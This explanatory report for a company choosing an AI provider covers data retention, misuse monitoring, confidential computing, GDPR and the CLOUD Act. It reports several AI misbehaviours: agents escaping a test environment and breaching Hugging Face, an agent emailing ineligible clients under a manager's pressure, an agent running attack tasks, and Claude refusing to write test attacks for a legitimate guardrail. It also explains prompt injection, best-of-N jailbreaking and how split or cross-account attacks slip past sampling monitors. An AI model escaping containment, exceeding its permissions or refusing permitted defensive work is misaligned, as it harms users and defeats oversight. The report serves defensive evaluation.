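Courts can override a provider's deletion schedule. After The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep chats it would normally have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never held their data. A provider with a 30-day limit may therefore keep data longer if a court or law requires it. Courts can also demand copies that the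 customer holds, even if the provider has deleted its own.

### Logs, saved state and zero data retention

OpenAI stores customers' text for two purposes. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs to help enforce its rules, and these logs can also contain the results of automated checks. It keeps application state, such as an uploaded file, because some functions need saved data to work.

Approved customers can keep their content out of OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs by using either Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention. Zero data retention also turns off the option to save answers in OpenAI's two main text functions, one of which otherwise saves them for at least 30 days. OpenAI requires customers to have one of these settings, or a newer alternative, before it will store their data in Europe.

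Neither setting changes functions that can't work without storage. The table shows how OpenAI classified some of them in early December 2026.

| Possible use at the subscription company | OpenAI function | Saved state | Eligible for zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat | Responses, Chat Completions | None with zero data retention, apart from short-lived exceptions | Yes |
| Turning help pages into numbers for search | Embeddings | None | Yes |
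| Keeping those numbers in a search index | Vector stores | Until deleted | No |
| Uploading the cancellation policy | Files | Until deleted | No |
| Continuing a chat from an earlier day | Conversations | Until deleted | No |
| Summarising old enquiries overnight | Batches | Until deleted | No |
| Training a model on past answers | Fine-tuning | Until deleted | No |
| Scoring models on a test set | Evals | Until deleted | No |

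A company with zero data retention can still call the functions that are ineligible for it, and OpenAI may then keep the data they save. For example, an engineer who uploads the company's test set of past enquiries to Evals stores customers' personal data there, even though the account settings still show zero data retention. Avoiding these functions can be more expensive. The overnight summaries would cost $350 through the Batch service but up to $700 as ordinary requests.

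The eligible functions also have exceptions. Prompt caching may leave encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Answers to background requests stay on disk for about 10 minutes, and spoken answers stay for an hour. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* similarly notes that its retention setting doesn't cover batches, files or managed agents, all of which need storage to work.

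A provider's data retention promise also doesn't cover copies the deployer makes. Microsoft's *Enable zero data retention*, an exchange on its support forum, lists application logs, prompt traces, chat histories and search indexes as data customers must handle themselves. A debugging tool that records all prompts can keep them for years after the provider has deleted its own copies.

### The dispute over Fable 5

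Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and required customers on every platform to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The change affected only organisations with zero data retention, some of which had negotiated it in their contracts. They could turn retention on for one workspace, a separate area within an account, and leave it off in the others. A request for Fable 5 from a workspace without retention returned an error.

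The day after the launch, Microsoft, which resells Fable 5, reportedly told its own employees not to use it for work (*Zero, with an asterisk*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an anonymous consultant who says many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". The consultant was giving an impression and offered no count, so it is hard to tell how many customers stayed away.

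In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that businesses not only pay for AI but also reveal their knowledge to it. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir gave a similar warning. Both men run companies that sell AI products, and their warnings concern the use of customers' knowledge to improve models, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't do. Keeping text for safety monitoring is a different practice, but a customer that doubts the promise not to train on its text has more to fear from a provider that keeps it.

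OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's retention rule on 19 August, when it announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across many requests without letting its staff read them. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was preparing to soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitored text in storage the customer controls, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

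The two companies differ less in their detailed terms. OpenAI reserves the right, with advance written notice, to make models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, whereas Anthropic applied its rule to a whole class of models. OpenAI may then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs on machines it manages, and its staff don't read the logs unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its automated checks flag and let staff read it.

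### What the companies have delivered

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, reports that OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September. OpenAI's documentation now lists it as an option and refers to the technical white paper the company promised in August.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards took longer. It was in public beta by 24 November, when Kovacs (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as supported, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. Anthropic's September announcement had also promised support for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, which Pogorelec doesn't mention.

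The June rule still applies to other customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to 30-day retention, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were added on 9 November. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't on the list, so an eligible company can use it with zero data retention under its existing agreement. The temporary exemption for the Fable models covers customers' "own internal business applications". A public-facing assistant may not count as internal, so the subscription company would have to ask Anthropic before relying on the exemption.

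### Why a provider might need to keep prompts

Checking each request separately can miss an attacker who keeps trying. In best-of-N jailbreaking, one of Anthropic's examples, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If a filter stops 99.5% of such attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A monitor that analyses the requests together can recognise the attack long before the 500th attempt.

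This example doesn't quite show that a provider has to store text, because a count of blocked requests per account would reveal the same burst. The case for storing text is stronger when no single request looks bad enough to block. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example in which several questions each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack. Pogorelec cites a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor needs some record of what earlier steps contained to connect them to later ones.

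Monitoring also benefits deployers, because some of the misuse Anthropic has seen came from attackers using credentials stolen from business customers. If someone stole the subscription company's API key, unusual traffic might be the first sign of the theft. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it needs some context over time to detect risks.

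The added benefit of retention is harder to measure because neither Anthropic's policy nor its September announcement gives the number of attacks that only stored text revealed, or that a less intrusive system would have missed. The benefits also go largely to people outside the contract, such as potential victims of an attack, while the customer bears the risk of disclosure. Few customers would therefore choose retention voluntarily. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt a similar one.

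### Why customers object

Some organisations can't let a provider keep and review their data, even if they agree with the safety argument for it. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. A law firm can't let a provider's reviewer read a client's file, even if the reviewer is careful and the access is logged. Organisations may also have to notify every client and change contracts when another company will hold sensitive data.

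Automatic deletion limits the exposure but doesn't remove it. If the subscription company handles 100,000 enquiries a month, a provider with a 30-day rule holds about 100,000 of its conversations at any moment, and an intruder could copy them all. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years under its general policy, and objects that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its criteria for judging something unsafe. A customer therefore can't predict which of its conversations a reviewer might open. Security researchers and biologists have the most reason to worry, since their ordinary work resembles what the monitors look for.

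By September the two companies' positions were much closer. Both accepted that detecting misuse requires storing some text, and both were building systems in which the provider's staff don't need to hold or read it.

### How the two designs work

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI still checks each request as it arrives. If an automated check flags an exchange for review or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the storage location but no copy of the exchange. Automated systems can look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert.

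Enterprise Frontier Safeguards appears to store more. Customers keep prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find such signs, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve from its storage or through an API.

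| | OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Location of text | Customer's storage on Amazon S3 or Azure | Customer's storage on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud |
| Text stored | Exchanges that a check refers or a sampling rule selects | Prompts and answers generally |
| Period | 30 days; the customer must not delete earlier | 30 days, as announced |
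| Keys | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt | Customer's own keys, if it opts in |
| Operator of the monitor | OpenAI | Anthropic, or AWS or Google when the customer buys through their own services |
| Signal | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Safety Case, without prompts or answers, to the customer |
| Human review | Customer, which may share content with OpenAI to appeal | Customer |

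Both arrangements leave the company with work to do. Anthropic charges nothing for its system, but the cloud provider bills for storage and data transfer. Half a million model calls a month, at 3,300 tokens each and about four bytes per token, take up only about 6.6 gigabytes. Staff time matters more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". If the monitor wrongly flagged one call in 10,000, the company would have 50 false alarms to investigate each month.

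The company also holds a month of conversations, which an intruder might steal or a court might demand. It needs to include them in its own retention policy and decide what to do when a customer asks it to delete a conversation that the provider requires it to keep.

### What the customer still has to trust

The provider's software can still read text stored in the customer's account, because it has to decrypt text to look for patterns, wherever that text is stored. Under both designs, the provider therefore promises only that its staff can't see the text, which is a weaker promise than saying its systems can't.

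Customer-managed keys give less protection than the name suggests. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes a key-management service in which the customer lets OpenAI's systems call the customer's own key service to encrypt and decrypt data. The customer can audit this access and withdraw it, but until then OpenAI's systems can have text decrypted. This protects well against someone who steals the stored files, but much less against a fault in the monitoring software, which already has permission to read the text.

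A signal that contains only a category and a severity level reveals little. With 20 categories and four severity levels, there would be 80 possible signals, or about six bits of information, less than one letter of ordinary computer text. But the customer has to trust that the software sends nothing else, and needs some way to confirm it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers the architecture feasible and verification the hard part. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

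### What the monitors may miss

OpenAI's selective storage is better for privacy but may leave gaps in the record used to detect misuse. Suppose an attacker splits a job into 20 harmless-looking requests, none of which triggers a check, and the system stores a random 1% of traffic. The chance that it stores at least two of the 20 is about 1.7%. With 300 requests, the chance rises to about 80%. OpenAI's actual sampling rate may be different, and its checks may select exchanges more effectively than random sampling, but sampling is generally much better at catching long campaigns than short ones.

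Storing each customer's text separately could also hide an attack that uses accounts at several companies. A provider that held all the text could search every account for the same unusual code. With separate stores, it would have to compare signals that contain none of the text, and two alerts labelled "cyberattack, high severity" don't show whether the same person caused both.

An alert that goes only to the customer won't stop misuse if the attacker is the customer or its administrator. OpenAI receives its own signal and can use it to decide whether to suspend an account. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going to the customer but doesn't specify what, if anything, reaches Anthropic, though Anthropic still runs automatic checks on each request.

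Mistakes are harder to correct when the provider can't see the flagged text. If OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged a hospital's work on infectious disease as weapons research, OpenAI's staff would see only a label. A reviewer could clear up the mistake in minutes by reading the text, but to appeal, the hospital might have to hand over what it had arranged to keep private.

### What confidential computing can prove

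Confidential computing uses hardware to address part of the trust problem. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect text while a machine is processing it, so whoever administers the machine can usually read the text from memory. A chip built for confidential computing isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that the administrator can't read it.

The customer also needs to know which program is running there. In remote attestation, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved. It releases the decryption key only if the fingerprints match. This would prevent a provider from quietly replacing the monitor with one that copies conversations.

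Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

A matching fingerprint proves that the approved program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved version has an overlooked bug that leaks text, the chip will still protect that version. Someone the customer trusts therefore has to inspect the code. The customer also still relies on the chip's manufacturer, whose hardware may have flaws. Attestation also doesn't make the monitor better at distinguishing a biologist from a terrorist.

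The protection also slows responses somewhat, mainly because the machine has to encrypt data moving between its CPU and its AI chips. The slowdown depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how much data moves, so a deployer should measure time to first token and output speed with the protection on and off. Even slow monitoring doesn't keep the customer waiting if it runs after they have received the answer.

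The monitor has to be updated as attackers change their methods, and every new version has a new fingerprint for the customer to approve. Inspecting each version first may delay a defence against a new attack by weeks, but approving versions automatically means trusting the provider again.

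## Security of the model, its suppliers and the system around it

Data terms limit what a provider does with customers' text, but they do not stop an attacker from reaching that text, or the billing system, by tricking the assistant or breaking into one of the company's suppliers.

### Why models follow planted instructions

Prompt injection works because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. The subscription company's standing instructions, the customer's question and the text of an attached invoice arrive together, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions to follow. Database software can be designed to keep commands and data separate, but a language model only learns in training to give trusted instructions more weight. That training makes it less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't prevent it entirely.

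Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user gets the model to break its developer's rules, for example by helping to write malware. Injection is a greater risk for the subscription company, because its assistant reads other people's text and can act on accounts.

### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models against both kinds of attack. Its newest comparison of American and Chinese models that includes injection is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026. CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated office and planted instructions in their emails, calendar entries and documents.

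In one test, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 published attacks against each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In another, an automated system kept inventing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. That test covered only one attack goal and one entry point, so CAISI only calls GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" than its Chinese open-weight rivals. The perfect score on published attacks is weak evidence of safety, since new attacks still got through. CAISI had already argued for this reason that tests need to adapt to each system.

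CAISI tested the American models, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and GPT-5.5, through cloud services with the developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Some of the American models' lead may therefore come from the filters. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between an American service and running GLM-5.2 itself, but results could differ for a service that hosts GLM-5.2 or for a smaller version of the model. CAISI tested a version that stores numbers in 8 bits, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressing a model further to fit local machines can weaken its resistance to attack.

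The Chinese models looked much worse a year earlier. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The gap has probably narrowed since then, though the two reports cover different models and attacks.

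Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they measured jailbreaking, so the result doesn't show how GLM-5.3 handles a poisoned invoice. The result matters to the subscription company mainly because a capable model with weak safeguards gives more people the means to attack the company, whichever model it uses.

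### Why rates from different tests don't compare

The number of attempts affects the success rate of prompt injection more than anything else. In Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, about 5% of single attempts succeeded. The rate rose to about a third with ten attempts and above 60% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, those rates would have been 40% and over 99%. The real rates were lower, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

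Suppose one provider tests its model with a single attempt per scenario and reports an attack success rate of 2%, while another allows 100 attempts and reports 39%. If attempts are independent, each attempt against the second model succeeds only about 0.5% of the time. The second model is therefore about four times as resistant to a single attempt, although its published rate is about 20 times as high.

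With enough attempts, attackers seem able to hijack any frontier model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. But attacks worked far more often on some models than on others, and the more capable models weren't always more resistant.

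Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common. An attacker who has beaten a company's main model therefore has a good chance of beating a less resistant backup with the same text, so switching models during an attack may not help.

Before comparing two published attack success rates, a buyer should check that both tests used the same attacks, number of attempts, tools, filters and definition of success. For example, an agent that starts an attacker's task and then stops may count as hijacked in one test and safe in another. If the conditions differ, the buyer learns more by planting harmless instructions in its own test enquiries, such as a request to add a particular word to the reply, and counting how often each candidate model follows them.

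### Suppliers and downloads

An attacker may target a model provider's suppliers instead of the model. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, which provided analytics for OpenAI's developer site, had copied the names and email addresses of some API customers. OpenAI said no prompts or API keys had leaked. But an attacker could use those details to send convincing fake emails to people who manage API accounts and steal their keys.

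Gateway software, which passes requests on to several providers, is an especially valuable target because it holds an API key for each provider and handles every prompt in readable form. Someone who slips malicious code into one release can collect keys and conversations from every company that installs it. Adding a gateway to survive outages therefore creates a new security risk. A deployer can reduce that risk by pinning the gateway to a specific version, waiting a week or two before installing updates unless they fix a known flaw, and setting a low spending limit on each key.

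Companies that run open-weight models depend on the site they download them from. Hugging Face is the best known of these sites, and CAISI got its copy of GLM-5.2 there. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in summer 2026 and breached Hugging Face's infrastructure. An intruder with enough access to such a site could replace a model with an altered copy.

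A deployer can compare the downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. This check offers little protection if the file and the fingerprint come from the same site, because someone who can change one may be able to change the other. Some older file formats can run code when opened, while newer ones such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a description of them.

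None of these checks reveals what the original developer trained the model to do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. It finds that American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The report is openly political, and its foreword compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, but the tracking problem matters to any buyer because a company that buys a finished chat tool may not know which model runs inside it. The company should ask the vendor to name the model and give notice before changing it.

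### What a certificate covers

Providers often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines a company's controls, such as whether it removes access when staff leave. A Type I report assesses the design of these controls on one date, while a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. An ISO 27001 certificate means that a company has a system for managing security risks.

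These documents are useful evidence about staff access, backups and incident handling. They don't measure how often a model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its input, so a provider can pass every audit and still sell a model that is easy to hijack. They also cover only the services they name. AWS's standard documents, for example, leave out Claude Platform on AWS. A buyer should ask for the full report and check which products and dates it covers, what exceptions the auditor noted, and which of the provider's suppliers it leaves out.

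### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism (2026) reported that, according to Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

People disagree about how much the AI mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, a company that responds by worrying only about attackers who use AI is focusing on the wrong risk. Sham interviews are an old way to target a company's staff, and a more resistant model won't stop them. But an intruder who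 hijacks an internal AI tool gains whatever access the company has given it, and the company can limit that access.

### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

A company can be safer with a model that is easier to trick if that model can change fewer accounts. As an invented example, suppose the subscription company receives 1,000 messages a year with planted instructions, and model X follows one of them while model Y follows ten. If X can change every customer's account, its one failure might close 5,000 accounts, which would cost $300,000 to put right at $60 each. If Y can change only the account of the customer in the chat, its ten failures would cost $600.

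To restrict Y this way, the back end takes the account number from the customer's login and adds it to every billing request. The model can send a request to cancel a plan but can't set which account it applies to. The restriction also stops the model from helping a customer who has two logins, or one who is closing a dead parent's account. If such cases make up 2% of 100,000 monthly enquiries and staff handle them at $6 each, the restriction costs $12,000 a month.

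Read-only access, which six of the teams in the Berkeley interviews used, prevents unwanted changes. For example, the assistant can explain a bill but not cancel a plan. It can still leak data if it reads many customers' records and can send text out, such as by email or web request. If the company gives it only the current customer's record, an attacker can steal little data.

Human approval lets the assistant do more, but it takes staff time. If 15,000 enquiries a month are cancellations and each check takes a minute, staff spend 250 hours a month on them. People who approve thousands of sound requests in a row also tend to stop reading them. For ordinary cancellations, the company can ask the customer to confirm instead. The app shows the plan and end date, taken directly from the billing system, with a confirmation button that the model can't press. Staff then check only unusual actions,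 such as large refunds. If there are 300 of those a month, checking them takes five hours.

These costs help explain why some organisations hesitate to use agents. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* argues that many companies and government agencies are delaying because the autonomy and tool access that make agents useful also make them hard to control.

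### Does configuration matter more than the model?

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, claims that it does, at least for small firms. The study simulates a Hong Kong asset manager whose agent has to email quarterly results to clients. Only 14 of the firm's 415 contact records meet all three conditions for receiving the results, one of which is consent to marketing. A simulated manager then sends six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never permits the agent to ignore the conditions.

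The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they said only that it "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". In the second set of runs, it reached up to 220 people. (The abstract's figure of 2, instead of 4, comes from runs with only three messages.) If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 400 such experiments.

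Voroshilov then added four controls to the vaguely instructed agent: a statement of its purpose in every turn, a contact search that returned only eligible people, a log, and a check before each email. Breaches fell to zero in 15 runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 18%. The results do not support the abstract's claim that each control is sufficient by itself, because the log changed no behaviour and Voroshilov never tested the restricted search alone.

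The controls also affected how well the agent did its job. With all four in place, it reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of the 15 runs. With only the log and the final check, it kept trying to email ineligible people and took 38 to 51 steps instead of 19 to 25. In two of those runs it emailed nobody.

This is good evidence that configuration has a large effect, but not that it matters more than the model. Ranking the two would require varying both, and nearly all the runs used deepseek-chat. The only others were two GPT-4o runs that ended early. The agent also faced a pushy manager rather than an attacker. Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, wrote the scenarios and scored the results alone. Models differed sharply under attack in the CAISI contest, so a deployer still has reason to compare them.

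Even with the conditions stated, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs, though it emailed them in only four. Someone reviewing only the sent emails would have missed the searches in the other 11, so a company needs to log what its assistant looks up as well as what it does, whichever model it picks.

### Filtering messages in under 100 milliseconds

A company can also put its own filter, or guardrail, in front of the assistant. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber uses. A small model compares each customer message with a list of what the assistant is for, then approves or blocks the message. Another check examines the final reply. Uber wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models called through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs couldn't do this consistently, so Uber tested five open-weight models that it could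 run itself.

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |

Uber chose the model that let through the most attacks because it also blocked the fewest legitimate customers and was nearly the fastest. The subscription company would probably do the same. Qwen3-30B-A3B blocks 1% of randomly sampled requests, and Qwen3-VL-30B blocks 4%. With 100,000 enquiries a month, the stricter model would send another 3,000 customers to staff, at a cost of $18,000. If the company faced 100 attacks a month, the stricter model would stop eight more of them, so it would be worth choosing only if each of those attacks cost the company more than $2,250.

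A median of 95 milliseconds leaves little time for the slower checks. On the serving system Uber later built, 90% of checks finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds, excluding network time. The system saves time because the filter writes only one token and the server can cache the roughly 93% of each prompt that stays the same.

Checking replies can add much more than 100 milliseconds to the customer's wait, because it removes the benefit of streaming. With a 300-token answer at 60 tokens per second, a customer who would have seen the first words after 1.5 seconds would wait at least 6.5 seconds, far beyond the company's two-second limit. The company could check only incoming messages, or use stored text for the riskiest replies.

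Uber's team also tested different instructions for the filter, using 2,076 messages that it built around four kinds of assistant. With only a general description of the assistant, the filter wrongly approved 25% of the messages it should have blocked. A refined list of permitted tasks cut that to 4.7%, while the share of legitimate messages blocked stayed at about 3.6%. Most of the gain came from catching harmless requests outside the assistant's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight. Detection of attacks rose only from 92.6% to 97%. Adding a list of forbidden requests cut wrong approvals to 2% but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked to 8.2%. The team based the correct answers on the same list of permitted tasks that the filter used, which probably makes the filter look more accurate than it is.

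Pal and colleagues designed the filter to catch malicious customers and did not test it against instructions hidden in documents. It checks the customer's message and the final reply, but none of the steps in between. If instructions hidden in an invoice made the assistant cancel a plan and then write a polite answer about the bill, the message and the reply could both pass the filter. Only a limit on the billing tool would stop the cancellation.

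### When the provider's filter blocks legitimate work

Providers run filters to stop misuse, and some of these filters require the provider to store customers' text. A filter may block a request, stop an agent partway through a job, or send the request to a less capable model. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI began using the older GPT-5.2 to answer some GPT-5.3-Codex requests that its systems flagged as a cybersecurity risk.

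Most of the requests such a filter stops may be legitimate, because real misuse is rare. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 95% of malicious requests and flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one it catches. Claude Opus 4.8 refused when Uber's researchers asked it to write attacks for testing their own guardrail, so they had to build the attacks from templates.

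The filters can also make published scores misleading. CAISI switched off the providers' filters when it measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the generally available versions have them on. A security firm that chose a model based on those scores could get worse results on the same tasks.

For the subscription company, a redirected request usually does less harm than a refused one, because a weaker model still resolves most enquiries. But a redirect is harder to notice, and the weaker model may be one the company hasn't tested. It may also be easier to hijack. The company should record which model answered each request, if the provider reports it, and its test set should include innocent but alarming messages, such as one from a customer cancelling after a poisoning or a break-in.

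## Where data is stored and where the model runs

The subscription company has promised to process its customers' data in Europe. Before it signs a contract, it has to find out where the provider stores text, where the model runs, and which governments can order the provider to hand text over. The answers can involve different countries. For example, OpenAI will store an Australian customer's files in Australia, but it may run the model in another country, and as an American company it has to obey American courts.

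### What each location protects against

Regional storage satisfies rules that require records to be kept in a particular country, and foreign police can't seize a disk outside their territory. Regional storage doesn't cover text that the provider sends abroad for the model to process and then discards. It also adds little for customers with zero data retention, because the provider saves very little of their data.

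Regional processing also keeps the text out of data centres elsewhere, where someone with access might read it.

Choosing where data is stored and where the model runs does not change who controls the machines. A court with power over a company may be able to order it to produce data it controls, wherever that data is stored. Protection against such orders depends on who owns and runs the service, what data it saves and whether its staff can read that data.

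### What European law requires

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, allows companies to store personal data outside Europe but requires a legal basis for each transfer, so that nobody can escape the rules by sending data abroad. The simplest basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough. For the United States, the decision covers only organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

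Without an adequacy decision, most exporters use standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient agrees to follow European rules. The exporter also has to check whether the laws of the recipient's country would force the recipient to break that agreement. These transfer requirements can apply even when the server is in Europe, because letting a separate company in the United States read data stored in Frankfurt also counts as a transfer.

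The framework may not last. The EU's Court of Justice annulled its two predecessors because of American surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies against them. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that a lower EU court upheld the current framework in September 2025, but an appeal is pending. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court allowed the president to dismiss, without cause, members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that this destroys the framework's legal foundation, since EU treaties require independent oversight and the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose cases led the court to annul both earlier frameworks.

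Officials on both sides disagreed in November. As Duball reports, Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side and didn't affect other transfer tools, such as contractual clauses. She may be right about this ruling, but contractual clauses don't bind American intelligence agencies, so companies relying on them would also have trouble if the Court of Justice again annulled the framework over surveillance. A company that already processes its data in Europe would have less to change, which is a practical reason to pay for regional processing even though the law doesn't require it.

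### How a US order can reach a server in Frankfurt

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The act lets US authorities demand data stored abroad from any provider under US jurisdiction, according to the *Initial legal assessment of the impact of the US CLOUD Act* (2019) by the EDPB and EDPS, two EU data-protection bodies. The authorities need a warrant or subpoena (Wahl, *CCBE Assesses U.S. CLOUD Act*, 2019). Mondaq's legal briefing *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty* explains that the test is whether the provider controls the data. So if an American company can retrieve a file from its server in Frankfurt, a US court can order it to do so.

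According to the briefing, this is different from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect foreign intelligence data without a court order for each target, within a programme that a special court has approved.

European law gives a provider little room to comply with a US order for data. CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act* describes two narrow exceptions: an international agreement may make the order enforceable, or someone's vital interests may be at stake. Otherwise, a provider could break US law by refusing the order and European law by obeying it.

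Such orders seem to be rare for business data. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that AWS has given the US government no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. This is the company's own count and doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports that University of Cologne scholars, in a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry, concluded that US law gives the authorities this access. That is compatible with AWS's figure, which counts actual disclosures rather than what the law permits.

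The act also has a reasonable purpose. Downing notes in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard W. Downing Delivers Remarks* that investigators who need a suspect's messages from a provider in another country may wait months for a formal request to go through. Few investigators will want the subscription company's billing chats. A law firm whose client is under US investigation has much more reason to care about the act, and zero data retention may help it more than a European server.

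### Do separate European companies solve this?

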